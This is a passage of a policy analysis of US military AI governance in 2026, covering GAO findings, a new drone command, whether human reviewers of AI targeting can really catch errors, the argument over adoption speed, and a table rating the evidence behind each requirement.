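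Auditors at the Government Accountability Office usually examine whether the Pentagon has the plans and guidance it needs, not whether its AI models work. In June 2023, they reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. In December 2023, they found that it had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce. Congress has since ordered an assessment framework, which is due in June 2027.

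Schuler reports that CNN found different parts of the military and intelligence community using different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. A minimum standard could apply everywhere, such as requiring another person to compare each AI-generated claim with its original source before anyone acts on it. A more detailed common standard might not work, because an analyst checks a satellite image differently from an intercepted call.

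#### The new drone command

Responsibility for training will also change. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the officials setting it up want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. They planned to give the services directions on robotics careers by 4 December 2026 and to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027.

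Dedicated careers could help reduce over-reliance, since people who stay with a system for years can learn where it fails. But the command's stated mission is to build affordable uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, with no mention of testing or operators' trust. The Senate committee's draft would make a similar command responsible for joint training and doctrine. The officials wrote that if Congress passes no law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

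### What a human in the loop needs

Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from human-rights groups, research institutes and a university. None of them represented the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software, so the hearing offered limited opportunity for a response to the criticism.

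The critics are right that human approval alone is little proof that errors will be caught. A person who approves targets can stop an error only if they have enough time to check, information from a source other than the AI system, and real authority to refuse.

A reviewer can catch an error only when all these conditions hold. Suppose a reviewer has enough time for 80% of targets, independent information for 50% and real freedom to refuse for 90%, and that the three are unrelated. All three would hold for only 36% of targets, so even a reviewer who made no mistakes would miss almost two-thirds of the errors. Unlimited time would raise the share caught to 45%, while independent information on every target would raise it to 72%.

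The time available to check each target depends partly on staffing. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes a US Army corps that used Maven with only 20 people and performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If each of 1,000 targets a day took one person half an hour to check, 20 people would each have to work 25 hours a day. On eight-hour shifts, the checking would take 63 people. An army could assign that many and still save most of the labour, but only if it counts checking as part of the work. Hegseth's strategy measures how quickly operations move, so careful checking would make a project look worse.

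Independent information is harder to provide. More reviewers would not have helped at Minab if they had all used the same outdated database. The directive calls for data sources that relevant staff can audit, which helps a reviewer trace a claim but does not guarantee a second source to check it against.

Whether people can use their authority to refuse depends on their commanders as well as the system's controls. The directive requires clear procedures for switching off a system's functions, and the Senate draft would require a way to intervene or end an attack. Neither protects an analyst whose commander complains about every delay. Records of refusals would show whether people use their authority. For example, if a system is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer approves 500 targets in a row, the chance that none was wrong is less than 1%.

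Commanders could measure this directly by planting known false targets in exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch. Bainbridge's warning against staged failures is a reason to plant them only in exercises and to tell participants afterwards. None of the US rules described here requires such a count.

### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues for faster adoption because he sees military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants troops to try new tools in the field, give feedback within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's June order presents speed as compatible with safety, since the order also calls for robust and controllable systems. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) nevertheless describes the order as a decisive shift in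 priority from caution to speed.

Quick retraining can defend an AI system by limiting how long a trick like striped paint works. The directive requires tests to confirm that developers can reprogram a weapon's AI rapidly.

Senator Ruben Gallego, who argues for stricter testing, warned in a letter to Hegseth that a rushed rewrite of the directive could endanger American troops and their allies (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited human judgment. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wants incident reports and details of safety tests to go to Congress, said that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. She is arguing for human responsibility, but a person with a conscience can still approve a wrong target if the information is wrong.

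Hegseth's memo treats quick repairs and quick switches to new models alike. Quickly repairing a known weakness usually reduces risk, but quickly switching to a new model brings weaknesses that nobody has found yet and makes operators' experience with the old model less useful. The case for speed is therefore strong for repairs and much weaker for new models in targeting. Neither side has published how many days testing adds or how many dangerous faults it catches, the figures that would most help settle the argument.

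### Which requirements have evidence behind them

| Requirement | Who must act, and by when | Concern it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, testing | Military services, before fielding and after changes | Both | Good that official tests find flaws, weak that repairs follow |
| Directive 3000.09, operator training | Military services, before fielding | Both | Suggestive, from a comparison of cadets with the public |
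| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Senior officials, before development and before fielding | Both | No public record of results |
| January 2026 strategy | AI office, within 30 days of a model's release | Neither directly | Plausible for repairs, untested for new models |
| Section 1513, AI security | Pentagon, with a progress report due by 16 June 2026 | Attack | Only written down so far |
| Section 1533, model assessment | Pentagon team, framework by 1 June 2027 and assessments by 1 January 2028 | Possibly both | Too early to tell |
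| Section 1061, notice of waivers | Pentagon, within 30 days of a waiver | Both, indirectly | Only written down so far |
| JSP 936 | British defence organisations, since 2024 | Both | Unclear |
| Political Declaration | States that endorsed it, no deadline | Over-reliance | A promise that nobody verifies |
| UN draft of May 2025 | Governments, if they adopt it | Over-reliance | A draft |

The evidence for testing is the strongest because testers can report what they found. The evidence for training could be similarly strong if the services recorded how often operators accepted wrong advice before and after a course, which the cadet experiment did not do.

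The boarding of the Chinese ship was stopped because officials went back to the original intelligence. The table has no row for that check, and no public account links it to a rule. If no rule or local procedure prompted it, officials may not check the next false report the same way.
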